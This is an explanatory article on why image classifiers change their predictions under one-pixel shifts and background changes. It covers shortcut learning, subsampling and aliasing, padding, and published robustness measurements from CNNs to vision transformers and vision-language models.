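# How image shifts and background changes alter the predictions of image classifiers

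## What are shift sensitivity and background sensitivity, and why are they linked to shortcut learning?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "otter". Shift sensitivity means its prediction changes when the picture's content moves a few pixels sideways or up and down. Background sensitivity means its prediction changes when the surroundings change but the object stays the same. Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups found both weaknesses in classifiers that did very well on the standard tests of the time.

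*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) shows that moving a picture by one pixel can abruptly lower the score that InceptionResNetV2, a widely used network, gives to the correct class. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes how ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service, labelled photographs of cows. It labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow".

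### What a classifier computes

The classifiers in question are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, the weights, change during training until the outputs match the labels of the example images. A network takes in a grid of pixel values and puts out one raw number per class. A last step, the softmax, turns the raw numbers z₁, z₂, … into positive scores that add up to one:

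score of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

A classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Because the scores add up to a fixed total, whatever the correct class loses goes to the other classes, and the prediction changes once one of them overtakes it. A small change to an image can therefore lower the correct class's score, sometimes by enough to change the prediction.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class matches the label. Researchers usually measure it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose benchmark version has 1,000 classes. The 2012 paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with 60 million weights that learned from 1.3 million of these photographs and reached a top-1 accuracy of just over 60 per cent, well ahead of earlier methods. By 2015 researchers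 were calling the best results on object recognition "superhuman". But top-1 accuracy is an average over one fixed set of pictures, each in one fixed position, so it doesn't measure whether a correct answer would stay correct if the camera moved slightly.

### Why researchers expected invariance to shifts

Most people in the field assumed that shifting an image would not change a classifier's prediction. The first reason was convolution, the operation that gives convolutional networks their name. A convolutional layer has a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5, called a filter. The layer multiplies the filter's weights by the values in one patch of the image and stores the sum of the products, then repeats this with the same weights at each position across the image. The sums form a feature map, which has large values wherever the image contains the pattern the filter responds to.

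Because the weights are the same everywhere, moving the image content three pixels to the right moves the feature map three pixels to the right and, apart from the edges, changes nothing else. This property is equivariance: the output moves in step with the input. A classifier needs something stronger, namely invariance, where the output stays the same. If T stands for the shift and f for the network, the two conditions are

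- equivariance: f(T(image)) = T(f(image))
- invariance: f(T(image)) = f(image)

Global average pooling turns equivariance into invariance by replacing each feature map with its mean, which discards position. For example, the row of responses 0, 0, 7, 0, 0 and the shifted row 0, 0, 0, 7, 0 both have a mean of 1.4. Azulay and Weiss prove the general case by noting that two maps that are shifted copies of each other have the same sum. If every layer before the pooling is equivariant, the features that reach the final classification step do not depend on where the object was.

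Networks also discard position gradually in earlier layers. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in a small window, for example 2 by 2. The network often then subsamples the map, keeping only every s-th value in each direction, where s is the stride. A stride of 2 halves the height and width. In *Deep Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, Kainz describes the invariance from max pooling as approximate, because the output stays the same as long as the same maximum remains in the window. Kainz adds that striding works against this invariance because it can sample the map too coarsely.

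The goal of recognising a pattern wherever it appears in an image is much older than ImageNet. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network designed to do this, and its subtitle includes the words "unaffected by shift in position". Most character-reading methods of the time needed each character to be in a standard position, and Fukushima's earlier network, the cognitron, treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns.

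The neocognitron alternates two kinds of cell. S-cells detect features such as a corner or a line end. All S-cells in one sheet have the same input connections at different positions, so when a pattern moves, a different S-cell responds. Each C-cell collects signals from a small patch of S-cells and responds strongly whenever at least one of them does, so a small movement of the pattern leaves its response unchanged. Over three such stages, the sheets shrink from 16 by 16 cells at the input to a single cell at the end, and the tolerance to movement grows at each stage. The S-cells' operation is now called convolution, and the C-cells' is called pooling.

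Fukushima simulated this network with the digits 0 to 4, presenting each of them 20 times at randomly shifted positions. He reported that the response of the last layer was "not affected by the pattern's position at all". The network's wiring, rather than the random positions, was supposed to produce this result. He noted that learning is generally easier when the patterns stay in one place, so he had tested the harder condition. His claim is strong given that he used only a handful of line-drawn digits on a grid of 256 cells and gave no count of the positions tried. In his introduction, he says only that the response is "little affected" by position. Azulay and Weiss quote the stronger version as the founding motive for convolutional networks.

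Training practice gave a second reason for confidence. Photographs vary in size, but a network takes inputs of one size, typically 224 by 224 pixels. During training, the software cuts a square of random size from a random place in each photograph and resizes it to fit. The crop changes each time a photograph is reused, so the network receives the same otter further left, further right, larger and smaller, always with the label "otter". Random cropping is a form of data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its images. Even a network without any built-in invariance ought to learn a good deal of it this way.

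If the convolutional argument holds, it gives what Azulay and Weiss call full translation invariance, meaning that the network produces the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, even when the pattern is unlike anything in the training set. Augmentation can give partial invariance, which covers only patterns that resemble the training images. InceptionResNetV2 has convolutional layers throughout and was trained on random crops, but shifting an image by a single pixel could still change its prediction.

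### What an ordinary test set cannot reveal

Nobody had made a comparable design argument for backgrounds. The way researchers build their tests largely explains how a classifier could score so well and still fail to recognize a cow on a beach. They usually collect a large set of labelled images and split it at random into a training set and a test set. The test images are new to the network, but they come from the same distribution as the training images, with the same habits of photographers and the same mix of places. Such a test set is called i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed.

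Suppose that 95% of the cow pictures in a dataset show grass and that no pictures of other classes do. A rule that answers "cow" whenever there is grass uses no information about the cow itself, yet it will label 95% of the cows correctly in training and about 95% in a test set drawn from the same dataset. Detecting this problem requires an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, whose images differ systematically from the training images. An example is a set of cows on beaches, where the grass rule would get every image wrong.

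Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues named this pattern in their review *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020). They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder testing conditions. A decision rule here is any relation between inputs and outputs, whether or not a person could put it into words. They note that students and animals also use shortcuts, and retell a story one of them heard from a colleague about laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour. The rats lost this ability when the experimenters controlled for odour, because they had been smelling the paint.

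### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

To show a shortcut under controlled conditions, Geirhos and colleagues built a toy task. Each image is 200 by 200 pixels and contains one shape, a star or a moon. In the 4,000 training images, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons are always in the top left or bottom right. Position therefore predicts the class perfectly, but horizontal or vertical position alone does not help.

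They first trained a fully connected network, in which every unit of a layer has its own separate weight for every input, with three layers of 1,024 units. It classified all the training images correctly and did well on new images that followed the same placement rule. When the shapes could appear anywhere on the canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0 per cent, about what guessing would achieve with two equally common classes, because the network had learned where stars appeared in the training images.

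The taxonomy in the review sorts decision rules into four sets, each inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, most of them useless. "Answer star if there is a white pixel" fails even on the training images, because moons contain white pixels too.
2. Rules that solve the training images. Some of these fail on fresh images from the same distribution, which is the familiar problem of overfitting. Memorising the 4,000 pictures one by one would be an extreme case.
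3. Rules that also solve the i.i.d. test set. The toy task has at least three: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Shortcuts belong here.
4. The intended solution, which goes on working on o.o.d. test sets. For stars and moons most people would say that this is shape.

An i.i.d. test can distinguish the second set from the third, but not the third from the fourth, however many images it contains, because every rule in the third set passes it. The training data doesn't determine which rule is the intended one either. The people who made those 4,000 images intended the classifier to use shape, but nothing in the images indicates this.

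An o.o.d. test exposes only the shortcuts that it disrupts. Scattering the shapes over the canvas breaks the position rule but not the pixel-counting rule, while varying their size would do the reverse. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, with three layers, a stride of 2 and global average pooling at the end, which scored 100 per cent both in training and with the shapes scattered. They rightly remark that this design prevents the network from using the position shortcut. But the score does not prove that the network used shape, since counting white pixels would have given the same result. A perfect score on two simple shapes also shows only that large displacements caused no errors, not how much the network's class scores changed when a shape moved by one pixel.

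### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two conditions that must occur together, one of which is a regularity in the data that a model can exploit. Grazing cows stand on grass most of the time, so any representative collection of cow photographs will link cows with grass. Background alone can also trigger a false label, as when a network they cite labelled a green, hilly landscape with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. Making the dataset larger does not reliably help, because a larger sample of the same world has the same regularities. People also use context, and react faster to an object in its expected place, but missing context reduces their accuracy much less than it reduces a network's.

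The other condition is the way the networks learn. This kind of training rewards any feature that separates the classes in the dataset, and does not require a full description of the object. The most common training objective, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works. Which predictors count as simple depends on the model's architecture, training data, objective and optimisation procedure, which together make up its inductive bias. Researchers try to set that bias by hand through the architecture, using convolution, and through the data, using random cropping.

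In their review of computer vision, Geirhos and colleagues list harmless changes that can completely alter a network's prediction: shifting the image by a few pixels, rotating the object, adding noise or blur, changing the background, and changing the texture while keeping the shape. They cite Azulay and Weiss for the shift and Beery and colleagues for the background. The review treats such failures as symptoms of one underlying problem, shortcut learning.

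The background case clearly fits the definition because grass is a cue that goes with the label in the training data but not on the beach. The same passage mentions no such cue for the one-pixel shift, and it is not obvious what the cue would be, since random crops had already put the objects in many different positions. Whether both failures should be called shortcuts is discussed later, after the measurements and causes.

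## How often does a one-pixel shift change the prediction?

In networks tested in 2018 and 2019, shifting an image by one pixel changed the predicted class for between one in twenty and nearly one in three images. Most of that variation comes from how the experimenters shifted the image, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the procedure.

In 2018, Azulay and Weiss tested three networks, VGG16 (16 layers), ResNet50 (50 layers) and InceptionResNetV2 (134 layers), on 200 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. They placed each photograph inside a larger image, filled the space around it by simple inpainting (software that generates matching surroundings), and moved the photograph vertically one pixel at a time. They called a network's output "jagged" if a one-pixel step moved the correct class into or out of the five highest-scoring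 classes. About 28 per cent of the images gave jagged output. The two deeper networks were more accurate than VGG16 but also had more of these jumps.

The 28 per cent figure includes every image with a jump anywhere along its path, and a longer path offers more chances for one, so the figure is not the probability that a single shift causes a jump. Azulay and Weiss measured that probability directly in the journal version, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2019. They took 1,000 ImageNet images and six pretrained networks from two common software packages, Keras and PyTorch, and compared the outputs for pairs of pictures one pixel apart.

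They measured the probability that the top-1 prediction changes and the mean absolute change, which is the average amount by which the predicted probability rises or falls, ignoring the direction. Either measure alone could mislead. If "otter" has a score of 0.41 and "beaver" 0.40, a tiny change in the scores can change the top-1 prediction, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 that leaves "otter" on top does not count as a changed prediction.

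### Cropping, embedding and rescaling

Azulay and Weiss used four protocols because every way of shifting a photograph has a side effect that could itself explain a changed prediction.

The crop protocol cuts a random window out of the photograph, as the training software does, and then moves the window by one pixel. The whole picture is real photographic content, at a size typical of the training images. But shifting the window removes a thin strip of the scene at one edge and adds a new strip at the other, so the two pictures differ slightly in content.

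Embedding on black avoids this because nothing leaves or enters the frame. The experimenters shrink the whole photograph, place it on a black canvas and move it by one pixel. However, the result is a small object with a hard black border, which looks unlike an ordinary training image. Embedding with inpainting replaces the black with generated surroundings, but these are also artificial. In the remaining protocol, the experimenters change the embedded photograph's size by one pixel instead of its position, which tests whether the weakness is specific to shifts.

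A one-pixel shift changed the top-1 prediction for about 5 to 14 per cent of the images under the crop protocol, depending on the network. The rate reached about 30 per cent under embedding. Crops have no artificial frame and embedding on black loses no content, but predictions changed under both, so neither the frame nor lost content can explain the whole result.

### Did the networks fail only because the pictures were small?

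One obvious objection to the higher figure is that the networks had never seen such images. Random cropping in training usually enlarges part of a photograph, so a shrunken dog in the corner of a black canvas is unfamiliar input, which might make any classifier erratic.

Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded photograph. VGG16 and ResNet50 expect inputs 224 pixels wide. When the embedded photograph was close to 220 pixels, a one-pixel shift or rescaling changed the prediction about 10 per cent of the time. At around 100 pixels, the rate for the more modern networks was about 30 per cent. Roughly two thirds of the failures at the small size therefore go away when the photograph is close to the size the network expects, but the rest remain.

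They also found the same dependence without any canvas. They measured how typical each of 1,000 centre-cropped images was by comparing its features in a late layer of ResNet50 with those of its ten most similar training images. For the most typical images, such as a close-up of a dog's face in the middle of the frame, both measures of sensitivity approached zero. For the least typical, such as a dog at a distance among several other objects, the probability of a changed prediction approached 30 per cent. These images came from the crop protocol, so an ordinary photograph with an unusual composition can produce the higher rate without a black border.

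An unfamiliar image, such as a tiny dog on black, is a fair test if the networks were expected to have full translation invariance, but not if they were expected to have only the partial invariance that augmentation can give. They had acquired a good deal of that partial invariance. The crop figures are a reasonable guide for someone who classifies well-framed product photographs. For a camera on a moving vehicle, whose pictures nobody has framed, the higher figures seem safer.

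### Searching for the worst shift

In all of these measurements, the experimenter fixes the shift or draws it at random, without first looking at the network's output. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) instead searched for the most harmful shift in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (first circulated as *A rotation and a translation suffice*). They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and, on ImageNet, shifts of up to 24 pixels in each direction, and filled the emptied area with black.

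Their most thorough attack was a grid search over 775 combinations of 5 horizontal positions, 5 vertical positions and 31 angles. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly every time. They compared this with a single random transformation. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, top-1 accuracy was as follows:

| Allowed change | One random change | Worst change on the grid |
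|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 73.24% | 60.42% |
| Rotations only | 67.90% | 44.98% |
| Shifts and rotations | 63.39% | 31.42% |

On the untouched images, the same network scored 75.96 per cent. Rotation accounts for much of the drop to 31.42 per cent. A random shift alone lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, while choosing the worst shift on the grid for each image lowered it by over 15. About a fifth of the images that the network had classified correctly were therefore misclassified in at least one grid position. Worst-case accuracy may be lower still, because the grid covers only 25 of the 2,401 whole-pixel shifts in that range.

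On two smaller datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), shifts alone also reduced accuracy much less than shifts combined with rotations. With shifts of up to 3 pixels and the same rotations, the grid search cut accuracy from 99.31 to 26.02 per cent on MNIST and from 92.62 to 2.80 per cent on CIFAR10. With shifts alone, accuracy fell to 89.80 per cent on MNIST and 66.17 per cent on CIFAR10.

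Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the attack succeeds because part of the object leaves the frame. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet images with a black margin wide enough to keep all the content in view. Accuracy on the untouched images was about the same as before, at 73.60 per cent, but under the worst shift on the grid it was only 28.03 per cent, compared with 60.42 per cent without the margin. Lost content therefore doesn't explain the attack's success. Azulay and Weiss also found that predictions were less stable for pictures on a black canvas.

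Harmful transformations were easy to find by random search. Trying 10 random combinations of shift and rotation and keeping the worst lowered ImageNet accuracy to 47.83 per cent. An attack that repeatedly adjusts the shift and angle in the direction that most increases the network's error lowered it only to 63.12 per cent, barely lower than after one random try. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the error against shift and angle and found many small peaks, where this method gets stuck. Testing a classifier with that method alone would therefore make it seem much more stable than it is.

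Searching for a bad shift changes more predictions than shifting at random because most images whose label could be changed had only a few bad positions. Suppose that the predicted label of every image in a test set changes at 2 of 25 allowed positions. A random shift then changes the label 8 per cent of the time, while a search succeeds on every image. The random rate applies to a camera that drifts without regard to the classifier. The search rate applies when an opponent can choose the framing, or when an object passes through many positions and one bad frame is enough to cause trouble.

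### The two formulas

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, defined both quantities explicitly, so results from different models can be compared. In the definitions below, I is an image, Δ is a shift, T(I, Δ) is the shifted image and f is the classifier. Square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false.

- consistency = average over images I and shifts Δ of [f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))]
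- adversarial robustness = average over images I of the minimum over Δ of [f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))]

The minimum is 1 if the prediction stays the same under every allowed shift, and 0 otherwise. Adversarial robustness therefore cannot exceed consistency, and it cannot rise as the allowed range grows.

Neither formula uses the correct label, so a classifier that labels an otter "beaver" in every position is perfectly consistent on that image. The grid-search figures of Engstrom and colleagues are stricter because the prediction must be both stable and correct. This measure is usually called adversarial accuracy, and it can't exceed either the ordinary accuracy or the adversarial robustness over the same shifts.

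### Later models: stable labels, less stable representations

By 2024, many of the standard models were vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others. Some had been trained on billions of images, and many people hoped that so much varied data would be enough to make predictions stable. Shifman and Weiss tested this with realistic shifts. They resized each image to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224 by 224 window, and moved the window so that it lost one column of pixels on one side and gained one on the other, roughly as when a camera turns very slightly. They used 1,000 ImageNet images in which the object stays inside the window at every position.

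They applied both formulas to the class label and to the representation, which is the list of 512 to 2,048 numbers that a network computes before any final classification step and that other software can use for other tasks. To decide whether a representation had changed enough to matter, they used it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 images of the same class. If shifting the image changed which picture was most similar, they counted the representation as changed.

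The results for a shift of one pixel, without any repair, were these:

| Model | Accuracy | Label: consistency | Label: adversarial robustness | Nearest image: consistency | Nearest image: adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.74% | 94.50% | 86.45% | 75.96% | 46.33% |
| ConvNext-T | 78.29% | 96.10% | 89.79% | 83.09% | 59.16% |
| ConvNext-L | 83.47% | 97.92% | 94.35% | 86.33% | 65.58% |
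| open-CLIP | 69.33% | 94.44% | 85.37% | 81.98% | 57.01% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 97.60% | 93.45% | 84.77% | 62.42% |

ConvNext is a convolutional network that comes in a small (T) and a large (L) version. Open-CLIP was trained on two billion pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2 was trained on a large collection of unlabeled images.

For DINOv2, the most accurate of the five, a random one-pixel shift changed the label of 2.4 per cent of the images. The rate for ResNet50 was 5.5 per cent, near the lower end of what Azulay and Weiss had found with crops. So the failure has become rarer but still occurs. For 6.55 per cent of the images, at least one of the eight possible one-pixel shifts, which include the diagonal ones, changed DINOv2's label. The instability is limited to this small group of images, and if the random shifts were spread evenly over the eight, an image in the group changed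 label under about three of them on average.

*Lost in Translation* is best known for the larger figure in its abstract, where it reports that one pixel can significantly change the representation of about 40 per cent of test images for open-CLIP and DINOv2. This figure measures changes in the nearest image, not in the predicted label, although people often repeat it as if four in ten predictions changed. Under the worst of the eight shifts, the nearest image changed for 37.58 per cent of the images with DINOv2 and 42.99 per cent with open-CLIP (last column of the table). Under a random shift, it changed for 15 and 18 per cent, respectively.

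Retrieving a different picture is also a rather mild failure. All 1,300 candidates belong to the same class, and if two of them are almost equally close to the test image, a very small change in the representation can swap them. For one test image that Shifman and Weiss show, of a baby with a lens cap, DINOv2's nearest image alternates among four pictures as the window moves, and they remark that the neighbours resemble the input. The result matters more for software that searches or compares images by their representations than for a classifier with 1,000 labels.

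Larger shifts change the prediction more often. When the window could move by up to 9 pixels, DINOv2's label stayed the same under every shift for 84.16 per cent of the images, and ResNet50's for 69.78 per cent.

The table gives little evidence that scale alone makes predictions more stable. ConvNext-L, trained on ImageNet with ordinary supervision, matched or slightly exceeded DINOv2 on all four measures, and open-CLIP's labels were no more stable than those of the much older ResNet50. More accurate models tend to have more stable labels here, the reverse of what Azulay and Weiss saw in 2018, when the deeper networks were more jagged. Shifman and Weiss say that accuracy contributes to this robustness. A plausible reason is that a more accurate model usually has a wider margin between the top class and the next, so its scores can move further before the label changes. Shifman and Weiss also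 found that DINOv2's labels were less robust on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) reports results for another design, XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers. The tests used cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Before modification, the small version had an accuracy of 82.0 per cent and a consistency of 91.4 per cent, and the much smaller nano version had 70.4 and 83.7 per cent. Across all shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction, the small version classified 70.9 per cent of images correctly at every shift, and the nano version 50.9 per cent. These rates look worse than Shifman and Weiss's, but the shifts are larger, and a cyclic shift leaves an unnatural seam in the picture.

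Michaeli and Soudry also compared several transformers under realistic shifts. ViT-Base, a plain vision transformer with three to four times as many weights as the others, lost the most accuracy. But when they moved the images by fractions of a pixel, it did better than the other unmodified models. A ranking of models by stability therefore applies only to the kind of shift tested.

### Models that answer questions about images

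The newest systems usually take an image and a written question and reply in words. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) cyclically shifted the images left and right by 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels and kept the questions the same. The questions allow only a few fixed answers, such as yes or no, so changes in the answers are easy to see.

On 560 images from NaturalBench, a set of simple questions chosen because models find them difficult, at least one of the shifts changed the answer for 19 per cent of the images with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 17 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Counting each shifted image separately, 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 7 per cent of Gemini's changed. For five smaller models with public weights, the answer changed for between 11 and 24 per cent of NaturalBench images. In one example, a two-pixel shift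 changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from "yes" to "no" when it was asked whether the picture contained two monarch butterflies. The model's probability for the answer changed by a large amount, so the change was not the result of a near tie.

These rates aren't comparable to the ImageNet rates, because the task is different, the questions are deliberately hard, and most of the shifts are much larger than one pixel. Some of the changed answers may be reasonable. A cyclic shift can cut an object at the border in two and put the pieces at opposite edges, which matters for counting questions. On another benchmark, SeedBench, shifts affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers for 31 per cent of images with counting questions, against 14 per cent for questions about the whole scene. But a border effect is unlikely to explain the butterfly example, where the shift was only two pixels. Rosenfeld and colleagues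 used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its rate can't be assumed to apply to 2026 models.

*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) reports that the accuracy of three vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, stays comparatively stable under small cyclic shifts of ordinary images from TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs. However, a model's accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and after a shift gets 5 of those wrong and 5 others right, its accuracy is still 70 per cent, but at least 10 of its answers have changed.

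Both studies include LLaVA-1.5-7B. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that at least one of the model's answers changed for 11 per cent of the NaturalBench images. The two findings are compatible, although they come from different benchmarks.

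## Why are convolutional networks not invariant to shifts?

Convolutional networks are sensitive to shifts mainly because they subsample their feature maps, so their output depends on how the image lines up with the positions they keep. The image's borders also give a network information about where an object is. Random cropping during training makes predictions more stable, but mostly for images that resemble the training images.

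### How a stride of two loses a feature

Apart from effects at the image borders, a convolutional network with global pooling is fully invariant to translation if it never subsamples, meaning that every layer has a stride of one. If r(x) is the response of a feature detector at position x, in the notation of Azulay and Weiss, shifting the image only moves these responses, so global pooling still gives the same total.

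Experiments on small networks support this. In *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) added global average pooling to a three-layer network without subsampling, and shifts within the canvas changed 0 per cent of its predictions on CIFAR10. Azulay and Weiss trained a CIFAR10 network without subsampling, modelled on AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet network. It was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for shrunken images on a black background, which were not in its training data. Its accuracy was about 0.8, similar to that of a version with subsampling.

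Designers subsample anyway because it saves computation. A stride of 2 leaves a quarter of the positions, so the next layer needs about a quarter of the computation. Azulay and Weiss did not think avoiding subsampling was feasible for larger images.

For example, a unit might detect a dog's ear but respond only when the ear is exactly at the centre of its receptive field, the part of the image from which it gets its input. If the ear is at position 4, the responses from position 0 to position 7 are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. A stride of two keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the pooled sum passed to the classification step is 1. If the ear moves one pixel to position 5, all four kept values are 0, and so is the sum. If it moves another pixel, the sum is 1 again. The classification step therefore receives a different value after each one-pixel shift, even though the ear is still in the image.

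The response need not vanish completely. Mouton and colleagues work through a row of ten values and a filter with the weights 1, 0, 1:

| Input | Response, stride 1 | Sum | Response, stride 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 6 | 0 1 1 0 | 2 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 6 | 0 0 2 2 | 4 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 6 | 0 0 1 1 | 2 |

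With a stride of 1, the sum is 6 in every position. With a stride of 2, the sum doubles when the input moves by one step and returns to its old value when the input moves by two.

The strides of successive layers multiply to give a network's overall subsampling factor. In InceptionResNetV2 this factor is 60, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance only for shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both vertically and horizontally, which is one shift in 3,600. They note that Simoncelli and colleagues stated this limit in 1992 for any system that combines convolution with subsampling.

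In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) trained simple digit classifiers on MNIST and then shifted the digits. The classifiers used global average pooling and had pooling windows of 2, 3 or 4 pixels. Accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the window size and dropped in between.

### When subsampling does no harm

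A stride of two is harmless if the values it discards can be calculated from the values it keeps. The sampling theorem from signal processing gives the condition for this. Any row of values is a sum of slow and fast waves, and a sharp spike contains more of the fast ones than a gentle hump does. According to the theorem, evenly spaced samples determine the whole signal if there are at least two samples for every cycle of its fastest wave. With fewer samples, a fast wave gives the same sampled values as some slower wave, which is called aliasing.

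Azulay and Weiss take over a term from Simoncelli and colleagues and call a feature detector shiftable if its response at every position x can be interpolated from the sampled positions xᵢ:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

B is a fixed curve that fills in the gaps between samples. By the sampling theorem, the formula holds when the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in r(x). (Mouton and colleagues use the same word for something else, namely that a shift by a multiple of the stride moves the output by a whole number of steps.)

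If a detector is shiftable, the pooled sum over the sampled positions does not change when the image moves. The proof takes three lines:

1. Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)
2. = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ)
3. = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

The first line substitutes the interpolation formula. The second swaps the order of the two sums, which is possible because r(xᵢ) does not depend on x. The inner sum adds up the whole curve B, and the total is the same number K wherever the curve is centred. The sum over all positions is therefore K times the sum over the sampled ones. The full sum stays constant under a shift, as it does in a network without subsampling, so the sampled sum does too.

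Suppose a broader ear detector responds with 2 when the ear is at the centre and with 1 when the ear is one pixel to either side, so the row contains 1, 2, 1. A stride of two keeps only the 2 if the peak falls on an even position, and keeps the two 1s if it falls on an odd position. The sum is 2 both times, although the individual values differ. These three numbers do not quite meet the condition of the sampling theorem. Shiftability guarantees a constant sum but is not necessary for one.

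Azulay and Weiss extend the result to pictures whose parts move by different amounts, as long as each detector's receptive field stays inside one part. This matters because InceptionResNetV2 also failed on video frames of an otter whose posture changed too little for a person to notice.

### Why the problem grows with depth

In a system made only of filters and subsampling, blurring the image enough at the start would remove the fast waves, and no later step could bring them back. But neural networks also contain nonlinear steps. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero, usually after the layer adds a learned constant that acts as a threshold.

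Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single spike and a copy shifted by one step. After blurring and subsampling, the two rows are 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0, which both add up to 8. A ReLU with a threshold of 5 removes everything from the first row but leaves a positive value in the second, so the sums no longer match. Whether this happens depends on the network's learned weights and thresholds, and it can also happen at each further layer.

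They measured the effect of depth by training readout layers on three pretrained networks. A readout layer classifies the image from an intermediate layer's output instead of the last layer's. InceptionResNetV2 has 134 layers, so a readout layer can take its input from any of the 133 before the last. With readouts from early layers, shifting the crop window by one pixel changed the label for less than 5 per cent of the images, and this rate rose with readouts from deeper layers.

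When one photograph was shifted, the pattern of responses in VGG16's feature maps moved along with the object, and the total response seemed to stay the same even in the last convolutional layer. ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 had sharper responses, and in their final maps the response stayed much the same after one shift but disappeared after another. This probably explains why the two deeper networks' outputs were more jagged than VGG16's in the 2018 tests.

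Deeper layers follow both more subsampling and more nonlinear steps, so the readout experiment can't separate their effects. The CIFAR10 networks without subsampling contained nonlinear steps and were still invariant, so nonlinear steps alone are not enough to cause the failure, at least in small networks and with whole-pixel shifts.

Stride can even help in a network without global pooling, where the last layers have a separate weight for every position in the feature map, so any movement of the map changes the output. Subsampling reduces that movement. With a total stride of 8, for example, an eight-pixel shift of the image moves the map by one position. Mouton and colleagues compared the outputs for original and shifted MNIST digits by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With shifts of up to 10 pixels, the similarity was 0.248 without subsampling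 and 0.447 with a total stride of 8. On CIFAR10, whose photographs vary more from pixel to pixel, the benefit depended on the size of the pooling window. The same change in stride raised the similarity from 0.618 to 0.791 with windows of 5 by 5 pixels, but lowered it slightly, from 0.630 to 0.610, with windows of 2 by 2.

VGG16 is a network of this kind. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced its fully connected layers with global average pooling and a single classification layer, then tested it on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction. The replacement reduced the average loss of accuracy, compared with the centred image, from 9 to 6 percentage points. They call the fully connected layers the primary source of sensitivity to position. That may be true of VGG16 under large shifts, but it can't explain the sensitivity of convolutional networks in general, because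 ResNet50 already ends in global average pooling and still changes its predictions after a one-pixel shift.

Vision transformers also subsample. A transformer that computes one set of features for each 16-by-16-pixel patch in effect uses a stride of 16 in its first step. Michaeli and Soudry describe vision transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. The gap was less clear in Shifman and Weiss's 2024 comparison, where the predicted labels of the transformer DINOv2 were almost as stable as those of the convolutional ConvNext-L.

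### How image borders give away position

Even a network with a stride of one is not fully equivariant at the edges of the image. Geirhos and colleagues say in a footnote to their star-and-moon task that a convolutional network would be prevented "by design" from using position as a shortcut. This is not true in general, although their own convolutional network did classify the scattered shapes perfectly.

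Convolutional networks are not invariant to shifts because of padding. A filter centred on an outermost pixel needs values from beyond the edge of the image. Most networks supply zeros there, which keeps the output map the same size as the input. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) trained a network to tell whether the same image patch was in the top left or the bottom right corner. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 by 5 filter, zero padding, and global max pooling, which passes on only the largest response. It classified every image correctly, whereas a shift-invariant network could only have guessed.

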